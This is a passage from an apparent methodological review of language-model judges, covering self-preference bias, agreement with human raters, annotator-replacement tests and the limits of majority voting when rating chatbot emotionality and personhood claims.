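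Eight models clearly favoured their own replies, nine clearly disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own reply 74.1 per cent of the time, 30.7 points above its baseline of 43.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own reply less often than its baseline, by 22.9 points.

Differences in quality may still explain some of that spread. The two benchmark models' scores for the same reply typically differed by 0.54 points, twice the tolerance for treating two replies as equal. The baseline also keeps the judge fixed and changes the replies, as in the weaker of the two tests above. If every judge likes something about LongCat's writing that the benchmark scores don't measure, this method will count that as self-preference. Having the other 19 judges compare the same pairs would settle this.

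*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the effect of writing style by having ten models choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. Every model then scored every set from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Seven of the ten scored their own sets higher than other models' sets. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's sets highly.

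After adjusting for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they dropped two judges that gave almost everything similar marks. But when they kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, its standard deviation was 0.41 points, so some judges probably favour their own work while others mark it down.

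Chae and colleagues also cite earlier work that supports an explanation other than bias. One study found that much of strong models' self-preference reflected objectively better output, and another attributed about 90 per cent of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty with hard questions.

Differences in quality probably explain much of the self-preference in simple comparisons. They can't by themselves explain the lifts in *Who Judges Matters*, because all four judges rated the same replies. But nobody has ruled out that a same-family judge sees merits other judges miss. The story-element experiment doesn't rule out a preference for familiar wording, because it gave judges no wording that could be familiar. Judges of emotionality read ordinary prose, where familiar wording is present.

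### When the judge is told the source

Telling a judge who wrote something affects its scores even when it has no preference in a blind test. Chae and colleagues took sets that a judge had scored almost equally and labelled each one either the judge's "own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the other label. Whether the label was true made no detectable difference.

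Six of the ten judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised them, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them. In a second experiment, with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Hiding the targets' names from the judges is an easy precaution, but it may not be enough when judges rate personhood, because a chatbot is especially likely to give its name or its maker's name when a user asks whether it is a person. Researchers can replace the name with a neutral one and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, since "I'm an AI model" is part of what the judge has to rate.

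### What would count as favour for personhood?

A high helpfulness score is good for the target, so extra points clearly favour it. Whether a high or low emotionality score favours the target depends on what its developer wants. In the invented example, C's lower rate for X would please a developer that wants its chatbot to sound less emotional, but a developer selling a companion app might want a higher rate.

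The possible causes would also bias ratings in different directions. A judge that often produces "I'd love to help" may treat it as a stock phrase when a model from its own family uses it, and so find less emotion in it than a judge from another family would. Or the judge may favour familiar replies in general, in which case it might score them higher for empathy, which sounds like a virtue, and lower for claims of sentience, which many developers treat as a fault.

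Researchers could separate these two explanations by having judges rate the same replies for both empathy and sentience. A general liking for their own family's replies would raise the double difference for empathy and lower it for sentience, while a higher threshold for familiar wording would lower both. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to report the direction of the difference for each property than to call it favour.

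A same-family judge may also share the target's training on how an AI should talk about itself. If both learned to say "something like curiosity" to avoid claiming a feeling, the judge may not count the phrase as a claim, though a reader who doesn't know the convention may well do so. The judge wouldn't necessarily be wrong, since this is a difference of interpretation, but its ratings could still make its own family look less human-like than a competitor that uses other words.

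### Evidence from emotional conversations

The most direct evidence comes from Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*. They had five chatbots talk with simulated users who grew more upset and more defiant over the conversation. GPT-4o, which was also one of the chatbots, scored every reply from 1 to 10 on respectful tone, ethical guidance, empathy and engagement. Gemini 2.5 then scored the same conversations. The averages over the four qualities were:

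| Target | Score from GPT-4o | Score from Gemini 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.79 | 8.04 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.27 | 7.58 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.00 | 7.28 | −0.28 |
| Emotional-Llama 8B | 6.98 | 6.90 | +0.08 |
| Cosmo 3B | 4.34 | 3.40 | +0.94 |

GPT-4o and Gemini both ranked GPT-4o first, but GPT-4o gave itself a lower score than Gemini did. Subtracting the average gap between the two judges on the other four targets gives a double difference of −0.36 points, which would mean that GPT-4o scored itself harshly. Most of that comes from Cosmo, a weak model that Gemini scored much lower than GPT-4o did. Without Cosmo, the double difference is −0.08, which is negligible on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o may simply use a narrower range of scores, and a double difference corrects only for a constant gap between judges.

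Deng and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's scores with those of three people on 70 conversations. The gap between its scores and theirs was about as large for GPT-4o's own replies as for the other chatbots'. But with five chatbots, there were only about 14 conversations for each, too few to detect a small preference.

This evidence is thin because the study tests one judge rating itself, compares it with only one other judge, and gives no margins of error for the double difference. The averages also mix empathy with ethical guidance. A higher score is better on all four qualities, so the study doesn't address the harder question of how a judge rates a claim to be conscious when it comes from a model in the judge's own family.

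Two studies of human-like behaviour could better address that question. In AnthroBench, three of the four targets have a judge from the same developer, and Mistral Large has none. A table of each judge's yes rate for each target would give a double difference for sentience, emotions and the other behaviours. The Apple study's judges all came from OpenAI, but its human labels could serve as an outside judge. Its main patterns held under those labels, which is evidence against a family preference large enough to overturn them, though a smaller preference could still have shifted the ratings by a few points.

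### Leaving out same-family judges

The obvious remedy is never to let a judge rate models of its own family. Contreras did this, and Badawi and colleagues left out each judge's ratings of its own replies. Such exclusions remove the direct conflict of interest, but different target models then have different panels, so differences in the judges' severity affect the comparison again.

Excluding judges from rating their own developer's models can change a comparison even when no judge favours its own family. With all three invented judges, X averages 26.9 per cent and Y 33.3 per cent, a gap of 6.4 points. If C comes from X's developer and therefore rates only Y, X's average falls to 18.8 per cent and the gap grows to 14.5 points. If A comes from X's developer instead, X's average rises to 33.5 per cent, just above Y's. Both changes come entirely from the severity of the missing judge.

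Researchers can avoid this by dropping the judge for every target. That works if only one family overlaps, but in AnthroBench it would remove the whole panel. Choosing judges from developers with no model in the study is cleaner, provided that those judges are good enough. Even then, a judge could favour a familiar style in a model from another family, because a model trained on another developer's output may write much like that developer's models.

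Nobody seems to have tested whether excluding same-family judges brings ratings of emotionality closer to human ratings. The nearest evidence is from Awuni and colleagues, who compared various panels with their balanced panel of four. Removing one family's judge changed between 2.2 and 13.4 per cent of outcomes. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two targets gave a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5 per cent of comparisons. Panel membership therefore affects outcomes, but these figures don't show which panel was right, and any change of judges will change some close outcomes.

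A balanced panel may do nearly as well as exclusion. With one judge from each of four families, every target has one judge in four from its own family, so the lifts in *Who Judges Matters* would add about 0.9 points to Llama's average and 2.1 to Gemma's. Favouritism would then make the families' averages differ by little more than one point. The biases cancel less well if some judges favour their own family and others mark it down, as in the story-feedback study. A balanced panel also doesn't correct errors that judges share across families.

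Two other remedies have reduced self-preference in quality ratings. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite all the replies in one style, which cut the self-preference of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This suits emotionality less well, because rewriting a message would change the wording that the judge has to rate. Yang and colleagues asked judges to compare replies on one quality at a time, which reduced self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average. The same approach could work for the separate cues of emotionality.

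For most studies, the practical course is to use the same panel of judges for every target, hide the targets' names and publish each judge's rate for each target. Researchers can then repeat the comparison, leaving out one judge at a time. If the ranking changes only when a judge from the same family as a target is removed, they should have people label a sample of the messages on which that judge and the others disagree. The sample should include messages from that judge's family and at least one other.

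## When judges agree with each other, do they agree with people?

Language-model judges often agree with people less than their agreement with each other suggests. In the best-documented case, which involved answers to questions in Indian languages, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but the judges agreed much less with people. Random error in the human ratings doesn't explain the gap. The evidence from studies of emotion and empathy is similar but less clear.

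### Why one correlation isn't enough

Two judges may agree because they share a bias, such as rating longer responses as warmer, rather than because they respond to the same qualities people do. Comparing their ratings with people's can reveal this, but only if researchers also know how well people agree with one another.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) report all three correlations in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. Their main dataset has 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) rated every answer on three rubrics. The rubrics cover whether a native speaker would find the language grammatical and natural (linguistic acceptability), whether the answer contains unsupported content (hallucinations), and whether it meets requirements that a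 rater can check (task quality).

| Rubric | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person | Judge with person, if only random error separated them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.50 |

The last column comes from a standard formula. If judges and people respond to the same quality, and each rater makes independent random errors, then:

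judge with person = √(judge with judge × person with person)

Noise in human ratings lowers the correlation between people as well as between people and judges, so the formula already accounts for it. The observed correlations are still lower than expected, especially on the first two rubrics. Dividing the observed correlation by the expected one estimates how well the average rating from a very large panel of such judges would correlate with the average from a very large panel of such people. The estimates are about 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality.

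A low correlation between judges and people is weak evidence that the judges share a bias if the people also disagree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges rated how comprehensive some legal reasoning was with an alpha of 0.41, while three people had an alpha of 0.09. Each judge's correlation with the people's average score was between 0.16 and 0.33, and the paper concludes that the judges share a model pattern rather than human judgement. The judges may share a bias, but human ratings this inconsistent would lower any judge's correlation. If the alphas are treated as correlations, the expected figure is only about 0.31 even for judges that respond to exactly what people respond to.

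### Giving judges and people the same target

Every correlation in the table is between two individual raters. Many studies instead correlate a judge's ratings with the average of several people's ratings, then compare the result with the correlation between two individuals. This comparison favours the judge, because averaging cancels some of the people's random errors and so makes the average easier to match than one person's ratings.

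On task quality, switching to the average of three people raised the judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, which would put them above the human figure of 0.474. The rise is what averaging alone should produce. If *n* people correlate with one another at *r*, a judge's correlation with their average is higher than its correlation with one of them by a factor of:

√(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

For three people at 0.474, the factor is 1.24, and 0.418 × 1.24 is 0.519.

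The effect is larger when more people's ratings are averaged. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a judge aligns with the average of 16 experts more consistently than one expert aligns with another. If the experts' ratings correlated with each other at 0.3, the judge's correlation with their average would be 1.7 times its correlation with a single expert. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which covers ratings of emotional support, also uses an average of experts but warns against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts.

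Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out one person at a time. The average of the other two becomes the reference, and they compare both the left-out person and every judge with it. They express each correlation as an angle:

cos θ = |r|

An angle of 0° means a perfect correlation and 90° means no correlation. On task quality, the judges' average angle from the reference was 60.7° (a correlation of 0.49), while the left-out person's was 56.4° (0.55). The judges were therefore 4.3° further from the reference than the person was. This gap was 11.0° on linguistic acceptability and 9.3° on hallucinations. The best single judge did slightly better than the left-out person on task quality, but no judge did better than the person on the other two rubrics.

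For a single rubric, the angle contains no more information than the correlation. The angle can be wide because judges use different criteria from people, but random error widens it too. The evidence for a real difference in criteria comes from comparing all three correlations.

### What else could explain the gap?

Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so could several other things. Independent random error in the human ratings is the easiest explanation to rule out, and a second test supports ruling it out. Mukherjee and colleagues found the weighted combination of all five judges' scores that best predicted the people's average score, then tested it on held-out answers. It left 55 per cent of the variation unexplained on task quality and about 80 per cent on the other two rubrics.

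Some of that variation is noise that no judge could predict. Given how well the three people agreed, noise should account for about 27 per cent of the variation on task quality and 37 per cent on the others. The judges therefore predicted about three-fifths of the predictable variation on task quality, but only a third on linguistic acceptability and hallucinations.

A compressed scale is also an unlikely explanation. The judges' scores were less spread out than people's, but uniform compression doesn't affect a correlation. Using ranks instead of scores changed the correlations by less than 0.02, and stretching each judge's scores to match the human distribution moved the angles by at most 0.13°. The compression was worst on task quality, where the judges did best. However, stretching can't restore a distinction that a judge never made, such as when it gives full marks to both a natural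 sentence and a slightly stilted one. This can easily happen on a scale with only two or three points.

The controls don't rule out unrepresentative raters. Three people with similar backgrounds or training may agree for reasons that other speakers of the language don't share, and the judges would then look wrong for not sharing that group's habits. Testing this would take a second, separately recruited group of raters.

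Cultural distance is also a possible explanation, and it could cause the blind spots. If all five judges learned mostly from English text, they might share mistaken ideas of what sounds natural in Kannada. The judges agreed with each other more than with people in all eight languages, but the gap ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. Some of that range is probably noise, since each language had only 60 to 300 answers. Mukherjee and colleagues add that ambiguous items and the judges' familiarity with the material could explain why task quality came out better.

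They also propose predicting which rubrics will cause trouble, before running any judges, by calculating how many independent dimensions the three people's ratings span. The result is about 2.1 for task quality and 2.3 to 2.5 for the other rubrics. But if every pair of people correlates at *r* and their scores are equally spread, this number equals 3 / (1 + 2r²), so it depends only on how much people agree. Researchers should still expect judges to match people less well where people agree less with one another.

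### Adding judges and training them

Averaging several judges' scores brings the result closer to people's scores, up to a point. In the table, a smaller angle means a closer match to the same two-person reference.

| Rubric | One judge | Average of five judges | Left-out person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° |
| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 56.4° |

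Two judges were enough to beat the left-out person on task quality, but five were not enough on the other rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would be enough. That conclusion is too strong, because their projection assumes that each added judge brings about 60 per cent of the previous judge's improvement, and the gains from averaging normally shrink more slowly. If further judges resembled these five, about ten of them should match one person on hallucinations. On linguistic acceptability, the results are too close to tell whether adding judges would be enough.

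Matching one person is a low standard for a panel of ten, though. On hallucinations, the average of an unlimited number of judges would correlate with the reference at just under 0.5, whereas the average of an unlimited number of people would reach about 0.73. Neither averaging nor a majority vote can remove the errors that judges share.

Fine-tuning three open-weight judges on people's ratings and preferences only slightly improved their agreement with people. This part of the study used 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The judges' average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.13, although the spread of their scores went from about a third as wide as people's to slightly wider.

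The best results came from showing a judge examples that people had already rated. For Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, adding such examples to the prompt raised the correlation with people's ratings from 0.106 to 0.184. Combining the examples with training gave the same overall correlation but improved agreement on all four qualities rated, including completeness, where examples alone had made little difference. Rescaling a trained judge's scores to fit people's was less effective.

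It is hard to say how poor a correlation of 0.184 is, because the health dataset pools its raters and nobody can calculate how well they agreed with each other. If they barely agreed, even an excellent judge would have a low correlation with them. These results show that training spread out the judges' scores more than it improved them, but they can't show that the judges share a blind spot.

### How far this applies to emotion and empathy

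The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to emotionality. Rating linguistic acceptability takes a native speaker's intuition, which the judges may lack for some Indian languages. Whether an answer contains unsupported content is at least partly factual, so it is an odd example of a subjective property. The contrast with checkable rubrics is also based on only one such rubric.

One of the study's hand-picked examples is closer to emotionality. A woman who has had a Caesarean writes in Malayalam that she hopes for a normal delivery next time. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the judges favour a full account of the possible complications, while people want the answer to reassure her before discussing the risks in proportion.

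The closest numerical comparison is in *HEART* (2026), where people and models chose the better of two emotionally supportive replies. Models agreed with each other 85.9 per cent of the time, people agreed with each other 79.5 per cent, and models agreed with people 78.7 per cent. Assuming that raters picked each side about equally often and that each figure compares individual raters, models and people would agree about 82.5 per cent of the time if random error were the only source of disagreement. The observed figure is about four points lower, a much smaller gap than the one for linguistic acceptability.

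Agreement between models and people fell to 61.3 per cent on ambiguous cases. When the two disagreed, the models more often preferred warm but generic replies, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way". A whole panel could share this preference. If it carries over to direct ratings, judges would rate stock phrases as more empathetic than people do.

The gap seems wider when the task is labelling the emotion in a passage of text. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three people and three models checked whether passages expressed a given emotion. For joy, the models were unanimous on 90 per cent of passages and the people on 69 per cent, but the models' majority verdict matched the people's on only 69 per cent. Across all the emotions, the majority verdicts matched on 58.1 per cent of passages. This rose to 65.8 per cent when the models were unanimous, so about a third of their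 unanimous verdicts still differed from the human majority.

*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) found much closer agreement with people. GPT-4o's ratings of emotional words and images often correlated with human ratings at 0.9 or more, though the correlation was lower for arousal (how stirring or calming something is). Correlations that high probably depend on averaging the human ratings, and a single word leaves less room for interpretation than a chatbot's reply to a distressed user.

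The specificity of the question also affects how closely models agree with people, as it did for agreement between judges. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) measured agreement among three experts, among three models, and between the two groups. Agreement between models and experts ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 for empathy in general, depending on the model and prompt, and from 0.46 to 0.71 for the narrower question of emotional reactions.

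None of these studies covers claims of personhood. However, Contreras found that models' self-descriptions matched judges' ratings of responsiveness better than they matched people's ratings, which hints that the same problem may arise when chatbots describe themselves.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Researchers often ask the narrower question of whether a judge can stand in for one more human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a rule for deciding. At least three people label the same sample, usually 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge or that person agrees more closely with the other people.

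Suppose two people label "I was so happy to hear from you" as emotional, a third labels it unemotional, and the judge labels it emotional. When the test leaves out the third person, the judge agrees with both of the remaining people and the third person agrees with neither, so the judge wins. When the test leaves out one of the first two, the judge and that person each agree with one of the remaining people, and the tie counts as a win for both.

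Over the whole sample, let ρ(judge) be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out person, and ρ(person) the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that person if a statistical test supports:

ρ(judge) > ρ(person) − ε

A judge passes overall if it beats at least half of the people. The allowance ε lets it do somewhat worse than a person and still pass, and reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.

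They applied the test to replies to queer teenagers seeking support, which four experts had rated on ten questions. Five of the six models passed on whether a reply was sensitive and open, only GPT-4o passed on whether it validated the teenager's feelings, and none passed on whether it seemed authentic.

The test works poorly for rare behaviours. If only 5 per cent of messages claim sentience, a judge that always answers no will tie with or beat each person on at least 95 per cent of them. It can therefore trail a person by at most 5 points, which is within even the smallest recommended allowance, so with enough messages it passes without detecting a single claim. Similarly, when rating whether summaries matched their sources, Mistral 7B passed by giving the top score 97 per cent of the time. People gave it 89 per cent of the time, and the model's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.10.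 Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight, which is essential for personhood claims.

The test also requires people to label overlapping sets of items, which is often impossible in large studies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if the test shows that disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, rises by less than 10 per cent. Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed very well on it, with an alpha of 0.90.

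Neither test can detect an error that the judge shares with the people. A pass also means little when people hardly agree, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In simulations, judges that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In AnthroBench, human alpha was above 0.2 for emotions and sentience but below it for empathy. Researchers would need a clearer rubric for empathy before they could learn much about the judge from a pass.

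## What does majority voting gain, and when does it fail?

A majority vote removes many of the mistakes that judges make separately, but not the ones they share. Language models share many mistakes, so a panel usually does better than its average member but often no better than its best one. Voting is most useful when researchers don't know which judge is best, which is usually the case for emotionality and personhood.

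### Voting with independent errors

The argument for voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges, *n*, each label a message correctly with probability *p*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance that another judge is wrong. The majority is then right with probability:

P = Σ C(n, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summed over every m greater than n/2

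Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose which *m* judges are right. If *p* is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100 per cent as the panel grows. When each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time with three judges and 90 per cent with nine. If *p* is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less accurate.

The invented judges A, B and C show how much independence can help. They recognise an emotional message with probabilities 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. If their errors are independent, at least two of them say yes with probability:

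(0.60 × 0.80) + (0.60 × 0.95) + (0.80 × 0.95) − 2(0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.898

For an unemotional message, the chances of a false alarm from judges A, B and C are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, and the same calculation gives 0.037 for the majority. The majority therefore makes fewer false alarms than B or C and misses far fewer emotional messages than A.

| | Reported for X (true rate 20%) | Reported for Y (true rate 30%) |
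|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| Judge B | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| Judge C | 43.0% | 49.5% |
| Average of the three rates | 26.9% | 33.3% |
| Majority vote, independent errors | 20.9% | 29.5% |
| Same vote, with C tilted in its own family's case | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| Majority vote, judges who differ only in severity | 24.0% | 31.0% |

When the judges' errors are independent, the majority vote comes close to the truth for both chatbots. It labels 95 per cent of X's messages correctly, compared with 90 per cent for A, the most accurate of the three judges on X.

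Majority voting also reduces the effect of a judge's preference for chatbots from its own developer. When C came from X's developer and raised fewer false alarms on X's messages, C's rate for X fell by 16 points. The vote's rate for X fell by only 1.9 points, because C's label decides the result only when A and B disagree. That drop still widened the measured gap between the chatbots from 8.6 to 10.5 points.

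In the last row of the table, the judges are no longer independent. They respond to the same cues and differ only in how strong the cues must be before they flag a message. B then flags every message that A flags, and C flags every message that B flags. The majority label is always B's label, so the other two judges add nothing. Severity was the largest source of disagreement in Sunkavalli's study of essay scores, so real panels probably fall between this case and full independence.

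### The effective number of judges

The effective number of judges expresses the cost of correlated errors. Suppose *k* judges each have errors with variance σ², and the errors of every pair correlate at φ. The variance of their average error is:

(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The average of *n* independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives:

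effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The effective number of judges equals the actual number when φ is 0 and falls to one when φ is 1. For any φ above 0, it can't exceed 1/φ, however many judges researchers add.

The formula is exact for averages, but it doesn't determine how often a majority is right. Suppose three judges are each right on 60 per cent of messages. On 60 per cent of messages exactly two judges are wrong, with each pair wrong equally often, and on the other 40 per cent all three are right. Their errors correlate at 0.17 and the effective number of judges is 2.25, yet the majority is right only 40 per cent of the time. This pattern is contrived, but it shows that a vote can do worse than every individual judge even when all the judges are better than chance.

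### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the fullest measurement, using a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the tests used three natural language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge decides which of two hypotheses is more plausible. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as the truth. Another 1,000 items were pairs of replies from RewardBench.

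| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between judges' errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy of a vote with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

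On MNLI, the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five of them are equivalent to 1.96 on average, and adding more similar judges could not raise the number above about 2.6. The best single judge beat the majority vote on three of the four tests and practically tied with it on MNLI.

The predictions in the last row come from simulated judges that have the same error rates as the real ones but make their errors independently. Kohli estimated these rates separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, since any panel will make more mistakes on hard items. This adjustment explained only 6.8 per cent of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5 per cent with ten levels of difficulty instead of three.

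Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1 per cent) were wrong, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected under independence. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1 per cent of the items that split the panel. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses a similar problem in fact-checking, where a whole panel may approve a false claim because every judge misses the same error. It sends high-risk approvals to a further check against evidence, but no such check is available for emotionality.

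The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 on MNLI when the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature changed. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the vote's accuracy to 69.2 per cent. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors.

Choosing judges from different families helped little. On MNLI, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. But some pairs were much more independent, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout at 0.16, so it is better to choose a panel by measuring these correlations than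 by counting how many developers it includes.

Model family may matter more for other tasks. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) had models judge whether replies in a debate followed norms of conversation, such as being truthful. The judges often agreed strongly, and the paper attributes part of that agreement to judges belonging to the same model families. Accuracy estimates based on the judges' consensus did not reliably match the official scores.

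More elaborate ways of combining the ratings of Kohli's nine judges changed the results little compared with majority voting. Weighting judges by their accuracy improved on the vote by 0.2 points on MNLI and not at all on the other three tests, even though the weights were based on the correct answers. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without labels, ranged from 1.3 points worse than the vote to 0.8 points better. Weights meant to offset correlated errors were unstable, gaining 1.4 points on RewardBench but losing 2.5 on AlphaNLI. None of the other methods closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the vote and the result predicted if the judges were independent.

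### How much of this is error?

Neither of Kohli's tasks, inference and preference, requires a judge to decide how much feeling a message expresses. Inference items are still a useful comparison because people often disagree about them.

Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority readings. All nine judges missed the human majority's label on 51 MNLI items. Of these, 36 were in the third of the sample where people disagreed most, and on average about 35 per cent of people had chosen the panel's answer. The same could happen with emotionality. If 55 per cent of people call "so happy to hear from you" a polite formula and every judge calls it emotional, this method records nine errors, although nearly half the people agree with the judges.

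Ambiguity can't explain everything, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel's effective number was still only 2.67. The correlation between the panel's disagreement and people's was also only 0.301, lower than we would expect if the judges were simply reflecting human uncertainty. A divided panel is therefore weak evidence that readers would be divided too.

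Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This comparison probably favours people, because Kohli drew the ten labels for each item at random from the hundred available. A real panel of ten would keep the same members from item to item, and any habits they shared would lower the figure.

### The case for voting anyway

The best judge in these comparisons was identified in hindsight. Researchers need labelled items to identify it, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but on MNLI it was right 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for the majority vote. The nine judges averaged 67.5 per cent on MNLI, so a researcher who picked one at random would expect to do 4.5 points worse than the vote.

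*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, found the same advantage. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The judges checked whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer, and the researchers compared their verdicts with people's.

| Judge | Natural Questions (kappa) | TriviaQA (kappa) | HotpotQA (kappa) |
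|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Vote of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The vote beat the average of its three members by 0.02 to 0.03 on each dataset. It beat the best member on two datasets, by at most 0.014, and lost to Haiku on the third. Its errors also varied less across the models it rated. On one set of harder questions, the gap between the accuracy scores it gave and those people gave had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across those models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

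Much of the panel's large lead over GPT-4 on Natural Questions was due to GPT-4's prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725. These models are all long out of date, so the lasting result is that the vote performed well on every dataset, while the best single judge varied by dataset.

The evidence on voting is mixed for human-like behaviour. In the Apple study by Kim and colleagues, the judges' combined ratings matched people's ratings better than the best single judge's did, even though all three judges came from OpenAI. In AnthroBench, the majority label was rarely more precise than the label from the best of its three judges. Voting can still help when researchers might otherwise rely on a poor judge. For sentience, the panel's label was far more precise than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

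Large panels are harder to justify. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found no reliable benefit from expanding a panel from three to seven judges. The best of its methods for combining judges was a vote weighted by each judge's confidence.

### A council on emotional dilemmas

In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test that is closer to emotional language. They had 20 models respond to 100 personal dilemmas, such as whether to keep a brother's secret about being bullied. All 20 models then compared each response with one from a fixed reference model, seeing each pair in both orders. A group of 102 people made similar comparisons for responses from nine of the models.

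The council's ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.92 with people's ranking. One member, DBRX Instruct, reached 0.917 by itself. With nine models and no ties, 0.917 is the only possible rank correlation that rounds to 0.92, so the council and DBRX apparently did equally well. But DBRX was not an obvious choice in advance. It came tenth on the dilemmas themselves, and its verdicts distinguished between models slightly less clearly than the average judge's.

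The correlation of 0.92 is also imprecise because it is based on only nine models, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.66 to 0.98. A council of four strong models and a council of the smallest models each reached 0.88, too close to 0.92 to show that the full council was better.

Agreement on individual dilemmas was far lower. People agreed with one another 51.9 per cent of the time and with the council's majority 54.2 per cent of the time. If these figures are not corrected for chance, they are barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two replies. The overall ranking can still be accurate because it averages over many comparisons. A council like this may be able to identify which chatbot handles emotional situations better, but its judgement of any one reply is weak evidence.

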